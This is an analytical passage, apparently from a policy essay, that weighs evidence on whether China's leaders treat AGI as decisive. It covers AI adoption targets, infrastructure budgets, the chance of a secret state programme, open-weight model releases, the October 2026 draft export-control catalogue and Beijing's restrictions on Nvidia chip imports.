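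Provinces and state-owned companies also have roles. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, published an AI plan for 2026–2030 in July 2026. The plan repeats the national 90% target almost word for word and adds one that is easier to check, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. In February the head of the agency that supervises China's centrally owned companies told them to provide computing infrastructure and promote AI in other sectors, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

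The sector plans partly support Johnson's forecast of more prescriptive targets, since they include targets for the number of agents and firms. The strongest support for his view would be a national target for what models can do, but none of the plans has set one.

Some of the money also pays for using AI rather than training it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that Beijing was subsidising access to existing models and the purchase of licences for them. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, often for data centres that run on Chinese chips. The electricity subsidies also lower the cost of training, but officials award them according to whose chips a company uses, not how capable its models are.

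In September 2025 Sheehan leaned towards thinking AI+ would disappoint. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, which left local officials with less to spend on pilot projects. Investors were still wary after the crackdown on technology companies. AI is also much harder to introduce in a factory than mobile payments were in a restaurant. He did see some low-cost advantages, such as political cover for officials who want to experiment and the release of publicly funded data. Since then DeepSeek and other developers have raised large sums, which weakens the point about investors, but that money doesn't help a county hospital that can't pay its bills.

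### What officials have measured

By late 2026 the government had published two AI adoption figures that are hard to reconcile. In July an MIIT official said AI's penetration rate among major large and medium-sized enterprises had passed 30%, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on December 1, gave an NDRC figure of more than 80% for "key industries".

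Use of AI can't plausibly have grown that much in four or five months, so the two bodies must be counting different things. Suppose 80 out of 100 factories use AI for at least one task, such as spotting faulty parts with a camera, 30 use it in several departments, and 5 have reorganised their production around it. An official could accurately report 80%, 30% or 5%. The State Council's target is for the spread of smart devices and agents, which neither published figure measures, so nobody outside the government can tell whether China is on course for 70% in 2027.

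There is better evidence of activity. More than 30 national pilot bases now let companies test AI before they buy it, according to Xinhua. At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is working on 20 demonstration projects for industrial software. The NDRC says it will give priority to mining, work at height and emergency response. These are sensible uses of today's AI, and they have little to do with AGI.

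Some of the adoption has been for show. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but Sheehan cites an assessment in the newsletter ChinAI a few months later that called the results "shallow, narrow, and slow". In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer says local governments built data centres to meet official performance targets, often without asking whether anyone nearby needed them or whether the local grid could power them. Even the Xinhua article of December 1 includes a warning from the head of a Chinese research institute against rushing to adopt AI in schools, hospitals and government just because others are doing so.

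A call-and-response policy tends to produce this kind of waste, whatever the leaders believe about AI. If they wanted more than adoption, they would need a programme to pursue it, so checking for one helps show whether they do.

### What a central AGI programme would need

A state that set out to build AGI itself would need to gather many good chips to train one model, and would need someone with the authority to take those chips and the best researchers away from other work. It would probably want a guarded site, and its spending on the project would stand out from its spending on other technologies.

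China has a national project that sounds like pooling chips. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform meant to "centrally pool" the country's computing resources. It is connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, and more than 70 high-speed routes link the main computing hubs with other areas.

In practice the platform is a marketplace where more than 10,000 business users can choose among some 2,000 computing products from over 200 suppliers. Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to data centres that would otherwise stand partly idle. That is useful for a hospital that wants to run a chatbot, but training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, over much faster links than an ordinary network between cities provides. The network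 therefore does little for a race to AGI, although officials who knew where all the chips were could later requisition them. MIIT now monitors computing power across the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

Chinese clusters have been getting larger. In early 2025 the Skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate pointed to the 1,024-chip data centres that MIIT was funding. According to Asia Society, Huawei has since designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its chips. A dozen of these systems would contain nearly 100,000. The five-year plan of March 2026 also calls for officials to "explore" building ultra-large clusters. These are signs that the state wants bigger training runs than it used to, but not that it wants to carry them out itself.

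A rough calculation suggests that by mid-2026 a shortage of chips was no longer a complete explanation for the lack of a giant state training run. Xinhua put China's AI computing capacity in June at 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2.185 × 10²¹ calculations a second. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison for 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose the state had taken over a tenth of the national capacity and that the chips reached 40% of their rated speed, which is a reasonable figure for training. The time needed would be

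5 × 10²⁶ / (0.1 × 0.4 × 2.185 × 10²¹) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

The largest Chinese training run in the same comparison, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, about one thirty-third as many. The official total makes China's position look better than it is, because it adds together good and bad chips in many separate places, and the state would have had to move a lot of them. Many were also busy serving users. Still, a government that thought AGI was close and decisive would have had a strong reason to go to this trouble.

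No one seems to have the authority such a programme would need, either. The NDRC coordinates AI+ but, as far as outsiders can tell, doesn't tell laboratories what to train. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the state uses subsidies and procurement to make its preferred choices the cheapest, rather than directing firms to build specific models. The closest thing to a central AI project before this was a "megaproject" of about $300 million that followed the 2017 plan. According to ChinaTalk, it ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

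The armed forces could in principle be in charge instead. They are interested in AI, and Luong notes that the 2017 plan already promoted military uses. But purchases of AI for drones or logistics would only show that the military is one of the technology's users. Military funding for the largest training runs, or leading researchers moving to military institutes, would be evidence that it had taken over frontier work. The leading companies' finances don't suggest a takeover. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that Chinese AI firms relied heavily on selling shares and on bank loans. The laboratories also still publish their best models, which an army in control of them would probably stop. Procurement notices are an incomplete guide because they leave out secret contracts, and because a military unit can download an open-weight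 model without buying anything.

No public report has identified a guarded site. The local AGI institutes are open about their work. The projects closest in size to such a site are data-centre parks that the state-owned carrier China Mobile is building, some of them meant to draw about a gigawatt of power. China Daily has reported on these parks.

### The budget on a common scale

Several large sums cited in arguments about Beijing's intentions cover different numbers of years. The Bank of China's plan of January 2025 is for 1 trillion yuan over five years, or 200 billion yuan a year. That is about $30 billion a year, less than 4% of what companies were expected to invest in American data centres in 2026. This figure and those below use an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The period for the chip fund is assumed, because the fund has no fixed spending schedule.

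| Plan or spending | Who pays | Total | Yuan a year | Dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third national chip fund | State investors | $47 billion, here spread over five years | 63 billion | $9 billion |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI plan | Alibaba | 380 billion yuan over three years | 127 billion | $19 billion |
| Bank of China's AI plan | A state bank, through loans, investments and insurance | 1 trillion yuan over five years | 200 billion | $30 billion |
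| Data-centre grid reported in June 2026 | Not announced | 2 trillion yuan over five years | 400 billion | $60 billion |
| Computing networks, 2026–2030 | Mainly companies | 4 trillion yuan over five years | 800 billion | $119 billion |
| Underground pipelines, 2026–2030 | Not broken down | 5 trillion yuan over five years | 1 trillion | $149 billion |
| Chinese AI investment in 2026 | Mainly companies | One year | 932 billion | $139 billion |
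| US data-centre investment in 2026 | Mainly companies | One year | 5.4 trillion | $800 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. A Bank of China loan could pay for an Alibaba data centre that also belongs to the national computing network.

Companies are expected to provide most of the 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, the figure that looks most like a state crash programme. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that an NDRC spokesperson said this when giving the figure at a press conference on July 31, 2026. Companies were going to spend much of this anyway. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI firms to invest 932 billion yuan in 2026 and over 1.2 trillion in 2027, which together would be more than half of the NDRC's five-year total. Some of that spending goes abroad, but the NDRC seems to have been largely describing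 a boom in private investment rather than paying for one.

At the same press conference, the NDRC put spending on underground pipes for gas, water and heating at about 5 trillion yuan. Computing is one of six "networks" in a programme to raise domestic demand, along with water, power, telecommunications, pipelines and logistics. The comparison shows that the computing budget isn't out of line with ordinary Chinese infrastructure spending. It doesn't show which of these the leaders care about most, because a government can need pipes whatever it thinks of AI.

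The 2 trillion yuan plan is weaker evidence. In June, Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* relayed a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, about a planned data center network. The NDRC would design it, China Mobile and China Telecom would mostly run it, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) responded that officials had announced the same figure in January 2025, and called the sum "peanuts".

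The Bank of China's plan had strong political backing. Officials from the NDRC, MOST and MIIT attended the launch, where the bank's chairman called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security, according to ChinaTalk. He also named the computing centres in China's eight official hubs as a priority. But banks expect repayment, which makes loans a poor way to fund a long-term attempt to build AGI.

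Alibaba's 380 billion yuan is the one sum in the table with an explicit link to AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a commercial argument for spending the company's own money. He argued that wages make up about half of the world economy, so a technology that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has also raised its 2026 budget for AI infrastructure by at least 25%, according to unnamed sources cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026).

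These dollar figures make China's effort look smaller than it is. Data centres cost much less to build in China, and the state leads a large part of the spending, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis summarised in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. Goldman put China's data-centre capacity in mid-2025 at 60% of America's. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts capacity at the end of 2026 at 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, which makes China's 43% of America's. Both shares are far higher than China's 17% of the spending. But data-centre capacity includes ordinary servers, and the investment bank Jefferies says Chinese cloud companies are only now moving most of their investment to AI chips.

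Low spending also doesn't always mean low ambition. Rhodium attributes a fall in Tencent's investment during 2025 to difficulty getting AI chips. Jefferies found that Chinese cloud companies invested 111% of their cloud revenue in the year to June 2026, close to their American rivals' 119%. So Chinese cloud companies seem to be trying about as hard as American ones for the size of their businesses.

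The state has not made up the difference. In November, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026) quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Rhodium expects that even if Beijing invests more aggressively, most of the money will go to chips rather than frontier laboratories. This is fairly good evidence against Beijing believing that AI is decisive and near, because the sums DeepSeek lacks are small next to the state's other commitments. It is much weaker evidence against Beijing believing that AI is decisive but distant, since leaders with that belief could reasonably spend the next decade on chip factories and power lines.

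### Whether a secret programme could exist

All of this concerns money and chips that outsiders know about. Sheehan mentions that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz have asked whether the public emphasis on applications is a smokescreen for a hidden effort to build AGI. Beijing would have a motive to hide one, since Washington might respond with tighter export controls. Sheehan doesn't rule this out, but he replies that China's chips, money and talent are scarce, and that its leaders chose to direct their largest public push for these resources towards applications.

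The usual answer to the smokescreen argument, that chips, power and people are hard to hide, is weaker the smaller the programme is. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 100,000 would draw 150 megawatts. That is about 0.6% of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in China, where builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. One more data centre would hardly attract attention, and neither would 100,000 chips among the million or more that China is thought to have added in 2024 alone.

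Everlyn and colleagues also provide evidence on both sides of the question of how much outsiders can see. They tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and identified tenants building by building, which suggests that outsiders would soon discover a very large new site. But they note that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Knowing who rents a building also doesn't reveal what the chips inside are computing.

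But a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would not put the state ahead of its own companies. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. That is nearly 5 gigawatts, more than thirty times the 150 megawatts the cluster would use. Most of ByteDance's capacity serves its users rather than training models, but a secret programme meant to beat the leading American laboratories would still need much more than 150 megawatts. At a gigawatt or more, it would take over 4% of national capacity and compete for chips with companies that complain loudly when they can't get them.

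Researchers would probably be the hardest part of a secret state project to conceal. China's best model builders work for a small number of firms and put their names on technical papers, so colleagues and investors would notice if dozens of them disappeared. Chinese officials also don't keep secrets perfectly. In 2026 reporters learned from unnamed sources about travel approvals for AI staff and private meetings on limits to open models. These leaks are less reassuring than they seem, because the secrets that officials kept went unreported.

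Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the chance of seeing no credible sign of a secret AGI programme is 95% if none exists, 70% if there is a small one and 10% if there is a very large one. The lack of any sign then favours "no programme" over "a very large programme" by more than nine to one, but over "a small programme" by less than 1.4 to one. So a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI is unlikely, but a modest secret laboratory remains quite possible. Finding such a laboratory would be weak evidence of what Beijing believes, because a government that saw AI as a technology like electricity might also fund one as insurance against being wrong.

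Recent trouble at Chinese AI companies may be a better test. In November 2026 Washington tightened its limits on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to Reuters reporting carried in ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

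If the state had a large reserve of chips for frontier work, this would be a natural time to share it with these companies. The state could also give them room in the data centres of the state-owned carriers, which own about a third of national capacity. Either step would be the clearest sign so far that Beijing was pooling resources for the frontier. The response reported by early December was commercial, with Tencent considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers.

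## Why Beijing lets its best models be published, and the limits it is drafting

If China's leaders thought frontier models would decide the balance of power, they would have an obvious reason to stop Americans from downloading China's. Chinese companies have published their models since early 2025, and the government has let them. Kyle Chan made this one of his three tests, and it is among the main reasons to think Beijing doesn't see AI as decisive.

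The argument is weaker while China is behind. American laboratories can learn something from a Chinese model's weights, but they already have better models, so a Chinese government that thought AI decisive would lose little by allowing the release. It would lose far more if the model were the best in the world. Suppose leaders who thought AI decisive and near would allow a release 50% of the time if the model trailed the American frontier, but 5% of the time if it led. Leaders who saw AI as a general-purpose technology would allow either release 90% of the time. Allowing the release of a trailing model would then favour the general-purpose view by 1.8 to 1, and allowing the release of a leading one would favour it by 18 to 1. Every major Chinese release up to late 2026 was of a trailing model.

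The whole series of releases is only slightly stronger evidence than a single release, because a government that has allowed one trailing model will probably allow the next for the same reasons, whatever it believes. Five releases at 1.8 to 1 each would multiply to about 19 to 1 only if they were independent.

### What companies chose and what the state allowed

The series began with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Webster thinks R1 revealed a smaller gap with the United States than foreigners had assumed, and that many officials in China had probably made the same mistake. If R1's quality surprised officials, they are unlikely to have weighed the strategic disadvantages of publishing it, so its release is stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about Beijing.

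Officials had plenty of warning about later models. Alibaba's Qwen models spread into software around the world. By June 2026 Chinese developers were building models with a trillion parameters or more while competing hard on price (Chang 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek published the full weights of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use them. Kimi K3, released in July, has more than 2 trillion parameters.

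Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each offer some open models and some closed ones. It looks as if the companies decided for themselves and the state did not object, since an order from Beijing to publish would probably have led to more uniform choices.

Once the releases had succeeded, the state endorsed them. Xi praised open source in his July 2026 speech, a year and a half after R1. But Webster points out that Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", goes back to the AI plan of 2017, whose drafters meant open-source software and the sharing of advances between industries. Xi was applying an old slogan to a policy that companies had largely made.

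### Reasons to publish that have nothing to do with AGI

An open release is advertising for a start-up. Webster notes that the attention DeepSeek received showed others how to attract investors and staff. The shortage of chips, which made Moonshot stop taking new subscriptions, is another reason to publish a model, because other companies can serve it once its weights are public. Alibaba has a different reason to publish Qwen. Developers who like it may go on to rent computing power from Alibaba's cloud business.

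The government has its own reasons for letting companies publish their models. One is the foreign dependence on Chinese technology that Kendra Schaefer described. Another, which Webster mentions, is that people who build on Chinese models might think better of China. American laboratories keep even their older models closed, which makes Chinese companies look generous by comparison. Webster also suggests that leaders who resent American chip controls may enjoy seeing Chinese models undercut American ones on price.

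That last motive could appeal to a government that was racing. American laboratories use their revenue to pay for larger training runs, so a rival that gave away a nearly equal model might slow them down. A government that was behind could therefore publish its models because it thought the race was decisive, and hope to catch up while the American laboratories slowed. I know of no evidence that Beijing reasons this way, but the possibility makes openness a poorer guide to its beliefs.

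China also has an institution to support its hope of winning friends abroad, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it founded in July. The Ministry of Commerce has since promised the organization's members "more convenience and support" when they need Chinese technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making, according to Xinhua. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to state television, contrasts China's approach with American plans that sort countries by how far Washington trusts them. It says China's standards rest on objective technical limits and do not discriminate. But the promise to members also sorts countries, though more mildly, and Beijing could have made it either to win customers or to build a bloc.

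### Whether the models were dangerous enough to stop

Officials may also have allowed the releases because none of the models frightened them. Webster considers two dangers that might change their minds. One is that dissidents could run an open model free of state censorship and use it to organise. He doubts that this worries officials much, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts.

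He takes cyberattacks more seriously. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Webster reports that the two governments rated recent top Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber ability. If Chinese testers reached a similar result, allowing K3's publication was an easy decision. It is weak evidence of what officials would do with a model that could break into Chinese banks or power stations, especially since a developer can't recall published weights or cut off someone who misuses them.

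### Mythos and the meetings of mid-2026

Chinese officials did have a more dangerous model to think about in 2026: Mythos, which the American company Anthropic built for cybersecurity work. In June Washington ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. State media voiced similar fears. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos, although his company sells security products to the government and would gain from the alarm.

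This is some of the best evidence that Chinese officials regard certain frontier models as instruments of state power, but it doesn't show that they believe AI is decisive. A country can fear a rival's new weapon and still expect to match it within a year, and defenders can use a model like Mythos to find and repair the same flaws.

The same Reuters story, published on July 8, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. NDRC officials also attended. According to the unnamed sources, the talks covered the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when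 or whether they would take effect.

Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised the proposals, and Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) stressed that regulators had not decided.

Reuters looked for clues to the ministry's plans in a May discussion among Chinese legal experts, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court had summarised. The experts proposed tiers much like those Cheung and Wang describe, with the most sensitive frontier models kept inside China or barred from public release. The experts had no power to set this policy, but their top tier is a useful standard for judging what the ministry did next.

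### What the October draft says

On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26.

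The unnamed sources were right about the ministry's direction, and the draft predates their story. Yuyuan Tantian says officials began work on it in the first half of 2026, and quotes two lawyers who took part in the discussions and saw the technical limits change as the industry advanced. The July meetings were therefore probably consultations on this draft, and the plan for new controls cannot have been a reaction to the release of Kimi K3.

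The table shows the main AI items as described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), from the magazine Nanfengchuang. "Core" and "important" are categories in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive of the two.

| Field | Banned | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large models | Models that offer a service after training on China's core data | Models that do so after training on important data; core technology of models above any one of three thresholds |
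| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Cybersecurity | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | Nothing | Design of advanced AI and memory chips; methods for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

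The reported threshold of 2 trillion parameters is correct, and it is one of three. The figure appears in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) and in Chan Ho-him's Associated Press story, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Rong and Yuyuan Tantian add that a model is also restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations or if its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

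The size and computing thresholds catch different models. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but its size alone makes it restricted. Many Chinese laboratories build models this way to save computing power, so for them the limit on size will often matter first. The computing threshold is about seven times what Alibaba's Qwen3-Max needed in 2025.

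The top-ten rule is the most useful for judging Beijing's motives because it measures a model against its competitors rather than against any particular danger. An unchanged model could become free to export once ten better ones had appeared. This makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, and more sense as a way to protect a lead. The lead could be in a decisive race, but protecting commercial leads is also a normal purpose of the catalogue, and the ministry promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced.

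The thresholds for agents are lower than one might expect. One covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them, and another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. Rong thinks these thresholds could affect the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies moved the technology abroad.

### What the draft leaves alone

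The exemptions weaken the draft considerably. It does not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies that publish AI technology in future would need a licence, but they would get it automatically. In answers printed in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said companies could go ahead with such exports almost as soon as they reported them.

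Foreign customers could also keep using China's best models online, though they might not always be able to acquire the technology behind them. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or small versions that run on a customer's device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, notes that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue to expand abroad. The American order on Mythos in June was much stricter, because it was meant to stop foreigners from using the model at all.

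One part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue replaces it. Companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies, and this includes exports already under way. The rule applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. On the registration form, companies must give the recipient, the intended use and the price, which suits a sale better than a public release. But Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered before completing open releases, so companies are apparently treating publication as a kind of export.

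Registration would not require developers to get permission, and an automatic licence would be little obstacle. But either would give officials formal notice of each important release, which they have lacked, and a procedure for stopping one if they later wanted to.

### What it would do to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its core technology would be on the restricted list. But Moonshot published the weights in July, which puts them beyond the draft's reach. Rong concludes the same about K3, the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is below the size limit but in the top ten. The draft would mainly affect what Moonshot has not published and what it builds next.

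| What Moonshot might do | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Leave K3's published weights online | Not covered |
| Sell access to K3 or a successor over the internet | Not covered |
| Sell K3's unpublished training methods to a foreign company | Needs a licence |
| Publish the weights of an equally large successor | Automatic licence |
| Run an unpublished successor on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
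| Install an unpublished successor on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |

Under the fourth and last rows, officials could examine and refuse a request from Moonshot to install its next model for one bank in Singapore, but Moonshot would automatically get a licence to publish the same model for everyone, including the Pentagon. A government whose main fear was that rivals would obtain its best models would restrict publication more tightly than a single installation.

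The rule makes more sense if the ministry is worried about companies quietly moving valuable technology overseas. A private transfer can help a foreign competitor without benefiting China, whereas an open release at least wins users and goodwill. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, is above the size limit and, because it is closed, doesn't qualify for the exemption for public technology. Baidu would therefore need a licence to install it for a foreign customer, unless it released the model openly first.

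The draft also lacks the top tier that the legal experts proposed in May. It would ban exports of models that used core national data and of certain agents and hacking tools, but it would not keep a general-purpose model in China just for being very capable.

### Where the draft stood in December

Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Earlier revisions took longer, so the wait is not a sign of hesitation. The ministries published one draft in January 2025 (Zhong 2025, *China plans tech export rule changes*) and made it final that July in Announcement No. 28. The revision before that took about a year. If the new catalogue takes a similar time, it would take effect between spring and autumn 2027.

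It may also become milder. Duan and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, found that the ministries narrowed several entries on frontier technologies after companies commented on the 2022 draft, which benefited AI firms, among others. This time the ministries consulted the leading companies before publishing anything, so there may be less left to change.

Companies have continued to publish under the interim rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so in October, and in early December ITBear, a Chinese technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had published code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips and that Baidu had published an image-editing model. Neither of the releases ITBear reported is a frontier model, so they are a poor test of the new procedure. A pause in frontier releases would also be hard to interpret, because Zhipu and Moonshot were both struggling to get enough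 computing power for their next models.

### Solar panels, gene therapy and AI

The AI entries are limited evidence that Beijing believes the first country to perfect AI will dominate the others, because the same draft catalogue covers solar technology, which nobody expects to have that effect. Companies could not export the technology for making perovskite solar modules, a promising new type in which China leads, and would need a licence to export methods for large polysilicon plants. The draft also covers biomedical technology, including gene therapy and the genetic modification of dangerous microbes. Officials gave security reasons for the AI, solar and biomedical entries, and said that solar technology had growing uses in space and defence.

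The catalogue has also covered more mundane technologies. Until its 2020 revision, it banned the export of certain methods for making caffeine and vitamin B2. The January 2025 draft removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added materials for car batteries, with precise limits on density and capacity, much like the new limits for AI. Officials describe the current revision as routine, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says the revision covers only core and advanced technologies in the three fields.

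Calling the revision "routine" understates it a little. The 2025 draft added one technology, while this one adds 40, more than half of them in AI. The ministry also said it wanted to keep AI under human control and to work with other countries on the risk of losing that control, a concern that wouldn't apply to batteries. But the spokesperson used the same Chinese word, 失控, when explaining the revision as a whole, for the risk that technologies in all three fields might get out of control. For solar panels that can only mean that the technology spreads where the state doesn't want it, and it may partly mean the same for AI.

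A government with any of the beliefs considered here might put AI on such a list, so the automatic licence for open releases is more informative. Suppose leaders who thought AI decisive and near would include that clause 15% of the time, those who thought it decisive but distant 45%, and those who saw it as a general-purpose technology 60%. The clause then favours "general-purpose" over "decisive and near" by 4 to 1, but over "decisive but distant" by only 1.3 to 1. Leaders who expected AI to become decisive later could safely let today's models be published, provided they could withdraw the automatic licence in time. They would have to decide whether to withdraw it if a Chinese laboratory asked to publish a model better than any American one.

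## Why Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips

From August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged, delayed or blocked imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to approve for sale and Chinese companies wanted to buy. These restrictions have probably hurt Chinese laboratories more than the October draft's proposed limits on what can leave China. Importing such chips was one of Chan's three tests for a race to AGI.

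### From advice to a near-ban

Beijing's early steps concerned the H20, which Washington had barred from sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow again. On July 31 the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that might let outsiders track it or switch it off. The announcement is unusual because it was public, while almost everything else known about the Chinese side comes from unnamed people. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had privately urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

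The pressure then increased. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports, at first to enforce the advice and later also to catch smugglers. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case.

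In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a much better chip, with a 25% charge for the US government. Early in January The Information reported that Beijing had asked some companies to halt H200 orders while it decided what to do. A week later Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents not to bring the chip in, and that other officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. The Information mentioned an exemption for special cases such as university research. By the end of the month Reuters had reported conditional approvals for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 chips in all, and then one for DeepSeek.

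Those approvals seem to have led to few deliveries, if any. In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Beijing began allowing limited purchases after Trump and Xi met in May. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, The Straits Times reported, citing The Information. The total might be under 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed at self-sufficiency. In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Deccan Chronicle's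 *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Washington had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

The Chinese instructions are known only from leaks, but people have confirmed their effect on the record. Kress had every reason to report any H200 revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. So it is fairly certain that few of the chips arrived in the first half of 2026, but much less certain why Beijing wanted that.

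### How many chips arrived

By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and intermediaries had brought in small additional amounts, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, which is a rough upper limit on the number that reached the mainland through official channels. The actual number was probably between 30,000 and 90,000.

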